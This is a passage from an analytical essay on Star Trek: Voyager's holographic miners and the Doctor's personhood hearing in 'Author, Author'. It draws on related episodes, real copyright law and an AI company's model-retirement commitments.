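Parrent doesn't treat the Doctor as a reliable spokesman. The Doctor has friends, hobbies and a captain who will fight for him, which few other holograms have. He has never met the miners and can't fully know what their lives are like, yet he uses himself as the model for all of them. She worries that he makes them identical and interchangeable again, even though he is trying to defend them.

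She is probably right about the novel, and his position would explain why it contains no mining. But the Doctor isn't an ordinary outsider, because he began as the same program and remembers when people regarded him as little more than a talking tricorder (a handheld scanner). He knows more than any human about what it's like to be a new Mark I, though not about what months or years in a mine would do to one. The miners also seem unable to contact a publisher themselves, so if the Doctor has to keep quiet until he has their experience, they may wait a long time for anyone to speak up.

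Roblin is more generous to the Doctor. She contrasts him with Data, who wants to become human, and concludes that the Doctor "decided to side with his own kind". Parrent thinks he stays loyal to the crew. Two earlier episodes of *Voyager*, in which the Doctor meets holograms who have turned on their owners, mostly support Parrent.

### Holograms who revolt

In "Revulsion" (October 1, 1997), the Doctor and Torres answer a distress call from an alien ship. The only survivor, a hologram named Dejaren, has murdered the crew but says a virus killed them. He describes a life spent in a small storage chamber, where nobody came to see him unless they wanted something. The Doctor sympathizes, since his own crew once ignored him too. Dejaren finds flesh-and-blood people disgusting, and complains that keeping the crew alive took 59.2 percent of the ship's power. He tries to kill Torres, and she and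 the Doctor have to disable him.

The two-part episode "Flesh and Blood" (2000) is more relevant to the Mark I. Janeway had given holographic technology to the Hirogen, a species of hunters, so that they would stop hunting living people. The Hirogen used the Doctor's program as a template for holographic prey, which they improved until it could bleed, feel pain and learn. One of these holograms, Iden, remembers a hunter killing him over and over. He leads a revolt and sets out to free other holograms.

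When Iden calls holograms slaves, the Doctor says the word may be too strong. Iden asks whether he has his own quarters, and whether the crew deactivate him when they don't need him. The Doctor has no quarters, and he avoids the second question by saying that his colleagues respect and admire him. Without asking permission, Iden then has a hologram's memories of being hunted put into the Doctor's program to make him understand. The Doctor joins the rebels for a while. But Iden starts a religion with himself as its prophet and plans a massacre. The Doctor kills him and returns to Voyager.

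These stories strengthen the forced-labor view because, unlike the mining scene, they show holograms who say that their treatment hurts them and who fight to end it. Iden's people matter most because their programs descend from the Doctor's. If a modified version of that program can suffer, it's harder to dismiss the chance that the original can too. The encounter may also explain why the Doctor was writing about oppression a few months later.

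This evidence doesn't fully apply to the miners, however, because the Hirogen wanted prey that felt pain, and Starfleet had no reason to want that in a miner. The rebels' conduct also weakens their case. Dejaren is a murderer with a phobia of skin and sweat, and Iden becomes as cruel as the hunters, so a viewer can blame their grievances on malfunction. Parrent argues that "Revulsion" makes prejudice look like an alien problem that Voyager's tolerant crew have left behind. That picture of prejudice is harder to believe after "Author, Author", in which the mine belongs to the Federation and the holograms working there haven't hurt anyone.

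## What the two views disagree about: minds, law and replacement

Someone could accept that the Doctor is a person and still regard the holograms in the mine as equipment. They all began as the same program, but he has spent seven years treating patients, making friends and singing opera while they cleaned conduits and mined rock. How much this difference in experience matters depends on where a hologram's mind comes from, and *Star Trek*'s writers never settled on one answer.

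### What a miner has in common with the Doctor

The usual explanation is that a hologram becomes a person by running for long enough. The m0vie blog's review of "Author, Author" says that the Doctor became a person just because the crew left him on, and it reads an earlier episode, "The Swarm", as implying that his program was bound to become self-aware as it reacted to the world. At Boundary's Edge (2022), a review site, also takes it as established that holograms can become sentient with prolonged use. If they are right, the miners are developing as the Doctor did, but later. The m0vie blog concludes that leaving them running forever at such work is monstrous.

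It is hard to know how far the miners have developed. Given the Mark I's two-month memory limit, Starfleet must have either fixed that fault before giving the programs permanent jobs or kept resetting them, and no character explains which. A miner reset every two months might never develop beyond the program Zimmerman released, in which case the equipment view could be right about its mind. But if Starfleet were resetting the miners to stop them from becoming persons, it would have to believe that they could become persons.

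Other episodes suggest that a hologram doesn't need years of experience to become a person. *Flesh and Blood* (2021), a rewatch article, recounts that a Hirogen named Donik deliberately made the holographic prey self-aware so that hunting them would be more worthwhile. A commenter on the m0vie blog adds that Voyager's crew once took only minutes to create a holographic Cardassian doctor who could match their own, and that characters in a holographic Irish village became sentient by accident. The commenter considers this bad world-building because life seems hollow if people are so easy to produce. But these examples weaken the argument that the miners can't be persons because they lack the Doctor's experience. Donik's work is also a problem for the forced-labor view, because it suggests that holograms built with Starfleet's technology aren't all self-aware to begin with.

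The best evidence about an inexperienced Mark I is its behavior. Within moments of being switched on by Zimmerman in 1997, one copy is worrying about its replacement. The miners are calmer. In the exchange that TrekCore quotes, one recommends the Doctor's holonovel, and the other asks why and what it is. Flatfingers Theory's 2008 blog post *Civil Rights for Artificial Life Forms* asks why the miners wouldn't pass a Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a human's.

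The miners would probably pass, at least for the length of the scene. The second miner's question is harder to explain away than the first miner's recommendation, because the second miner wants a reason before acting on a colleague's advice.

The exchange is only a few lines long, though, and neither miner expresses a fear in it. Software built to talk to patients could produce those lines without experiencing anything.

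Norgard (2024), in *Artificial Life, Divinity, and Mythology in Star Trek*, compares the franchise's machines with Greek gods, and her argument suggests why people might overlook a holographic miner's mind. The Doctor doesn't age, eat or feel pain. She argues that such superhuman qualities set artificial beings apart from humans and keep them from being considered persons. These qualities also get artificial beings assigned to unpleasant jobs. Data, for example, takes night shifts and handles radioactive material. A miner with the Doctor's qualities would escape most of what makes mining miserable for humans, but it could still be bored or humiliated, and the Mark I takes offense very easily.

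The miners seem closer to the Doctor in his first weeks than to a replicator. That resemblance makes their treatment worrying, but it doesn't show that they are persons.

### The hearing

The legal question in "Author, Author" arises when the publisher, Ardon Broht, breaks his promise to wait for the Doctor's revisions. When Janeway says that authors have rights, he replies that holograms have none under Federation law.

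The m0vie blog describes several ways the crew consider stopping Broht. Tuvok, the security chief, suggests claiming that the novel reveals classified information, but Paris says a cover-up would convince everyone that the story is true. Chakotay, the first officer, asks about defamation, but they would have to prove that the story is about them. Tuvok then argues that if the Doctor has no right to control his work, he had no right to make an agreement with Broht either, so the contract is invalid. Paris objects that this concedes that the Doctor isn't a person, and Janeway decides to prove that he is.

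The m0vie blog prefers Tuvok's plan and compares it to the film *Lincoln*, in which the president takes questionable legal positions to end slavery. The comparison makes the plan look better than it was, because Lincoln's compromises were meant to free people and Tuvok's would only have recalled a novel. The plan would also have left open who did control the work, though a commenter on Jammer's Reviews suggests Zimmerman, as the programmer. It might have saved the crew's reputations, but the Doctor's own advocate would have been arguing that he was equipment.

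A Federation arbitrator hears the case over the link to Earth, with Tuvok representing the Doctor. Broht compares the Doctor to a replicator. Tuvok answers that he has never met a replicator that could compose music, paint landscapes or perform microsurgery (Busser, 2020, *'Author, Author' Can Teach Us A Lot About A.I. and Copyright*). Janeway had made the same comparison two years earlier to justify erasing the Doctor's memories.

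Tuvok relies on the Twelfth Guarantee of the Federation's constitution, which defines an artist as "a person who creates an original artistic work", as quoted on Stack Exchange. The novel is plainly original, so the difficulty is whether its author counts as a "person".

According to DeCandido's *Star Trek* rewatch, the crew testify on the Doctor's behalf, describing his lessons to Seven and his ambition to become an Emergency Command Hologram, able to run the ship in a crisis. Janeway tells the arbitrator that he disobeyed her orders and endangered the ship when he helped Iden's holograms. When the arbitrator calls this hardly commendable, she replies, "No, it wasn't. But it was Human."

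Her answer is clever, but it only persuades someone already inclined to agree with her. An owner would call disobedience a malfunction, as Zimmerman might. The arbitrator lists the Doctor's intelligence, creativity, ambition and fallibility, asks whether these traits are real or simulated, and admits that he doesn't know. He declines to rule that the Doctor is a person, but he extends the legal definition of "artist" to include him, which gives the Doctor control of his work, and orders a recall. The Doctor calls it "a hollow victory".

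TrekCore's guide to the guest characters says the arbitrator found a breach of contract, but the ruling quoted elsewhere on the site doesn't mention one. The difference matters because a hologram that could enforce contracts could perhaps negotiate the terms of its own work.

### An artist who may not be a person

The arbitrator put the Doctor in a category that the law reserves for persons but declined to call him a person. Plagiarism Today's *Copyright in Pop Culture* objects that the arbitrator answered the wrong question. The dispute was over whether a non-person can own a work, while being an artist might show that the Doctor can create one. The article also raises the question of whether elephants and pigs that paint would now hold copyright.

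The ruling is easier to defend as a stopgap. Courts can extend one right without ruling on the others, and Jammer's Reviews finds it realistic that an arbitrator would not settle the status of all holograms in one case. Unlike an elephant, the Doctor himself asked for publication to be delayed. But the arbitrator gives no test for deciding the next claim, beyond saying that the Doctor is "no ordinary hologram".

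That phrase hurts the miners' case, because they are ordinary Mark I holograms. The crew won by showing how exceptional the Doctor is, so the stronger their testimony, the less it helps a copy that has never taught a Borg drone or commanded a ship. The right he wins is also too narrow to free the miners. It might let a miner who wrote a novel control its publication, but it wouldn't release that miner from working in the mine.

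The ruling in Data's case would have been more useful to them, because it concerned the freedom to refuse. DeCandido finds it idiotic that nobody at the Doctor's hearing cites it, since legal proceedings are all about precedent. He says it established Data's sentience, which slightly overstates the ruling. Broht could also have argued that Data was a unique android and the Doctor a mass-produced program. Even so, both judges admitted that they didn't know what kind of being they were judging. Data's judge let him choose for himself in the meantime, while the Doctor's arbitrator left every other hologram's situation unchanged. Supporters of the two views disagree about much the same question of who should bear the consequences of that uncertainty.

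American courts have faced a simpler dispute. Computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in a picture and named his AI system as its author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author. As in the fiction, the question was who counts as a creator under a law written with people in mind. But Thaler wanted the copyright for himself, as the machine's owner, and there was no claim from the system itself. Under the American rule, Broht would probably have won, because a novel written entirely by a hologram would have no copyright for anyone to enforce.

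### Replacement, storage and worse work

Replacing the Mark I is the easiest of Starfleet's decisions to defend. Patients should have the better doctor, and a physician who loses a job to a more capable colleague hasn't necessarily been wronged. It matters more whether Starfleet then deletes the old copies, stores them or finds them other work.

If the holograms are equipment, the only objection to deleting them, storing them or making them mine is waste, but if they are persons, deleting them is killing. Storage has no close equivalent in human life. A stored hologram doesn't suffer or age, and somebody could switch it on again in a century, but it has no say in whether anyone does. The holograms who work as miners have company and an occasional holonovel, but the m0vie blog points out that *Star Trek* has long treated dilithium mining as the equivalent of penal servitude. The miners use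 pickaxes, which DeCandido finds absurd in the 24th century.

The answer may also change with time. If holograms gradually become persons as they run, switching off a new Mark I might harm nobody, while sending it to a mine would create a person in order to exploit it. Zimmerman's request to decommission the copies would then have been kinder than Starfleet's decision, whatever his motives. After several years in the mine, switching them off would be much harder to justify. Storage still seems the safest choice for an owner in doubt, because it is the easiest to reverse. But Starfleet could have asked the holograms what they wanted, which would have taken little effort.

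In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, committed to preserving the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences about future models, though it didn't promise to act on them. This resembles putting a replaced hologram in storage, but with the conversation that Zimmerman postpones in the 1997 episode. Anthropic's reasons included the models' possible welfare, which it described as uncertain, and users' attachment to older models. The comparison doesn't extend to the holograms working in the mine, because the commitments cover retirement, not whether a working model consents to its work.

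### Later stories

In Christie Golden's 2003 novels *Homecoming* and *The Farther Shore*, Voyager has reached Earth, and the Doctor's holonovel sparks a hologram uprising led by an activist, Oliver Baines. According to the Literary Treks podcast episode *The Farther Shore*, the rebellion brings the service industry "to its knees". Holograms are therefore far more important to the Federation's economy than a few hundred unwanted doctors would be, which gives the Federation a stronger motive to deny that holograms are persons.

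Bundy (2003) recounts in *Homecoming & The Farther Shore* that Starfleet arrests the Doctor, temporarily switches him off and decides to lobotomize him. Janeway asks Data to help fight for the Doctor's rights, which finally connects the two cases. In his *Star Trek* review of *Homecoming*, Earl Green interprets the arrests as a comment on the detention of "enemy combatants" after the September 11 attacks, so the novels' politics aren't only about labor.

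Baines, like the Doctor, thinks people will understand oppression if they have to play the victim, but he is cruder about it, and his players can't leave. A reader's synopsis on Goodreads describes him kidnapping dozens of people and forcing them to live as slaves in a holographic desert, where they build a pyramid under the whip. One captive, Vassily Andropov, protects a young woman named Allyson until a guard spears her. She then stands up, reveals that she is a hologram and pleads that she is a person too. Andropov finds that he still cares about her.

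Several readers on Goodreads complain that the revolt fades as the plot turns to a Borg virus. The Doctor regains his freedom because his friends break him out and then help save Earth, so the novels don't settle the legal question either. He also writes a sequel, "Photons, Claim Justice".

*Star Trek: Picard*, which began in 2020, takes up artificial labor through androids, which the Federation banned after android workers attacked a shipyard on Mars. Holograms remain legal, and the ship that Picard travels on has several emergency holograms, all with its captain's face. DeCandido finds it maddening that the series treats artificial minds so differently depending on whether their bodies are solid or made of light. The exemption may not benefit holograms, since the Federation goes on using them as staff.
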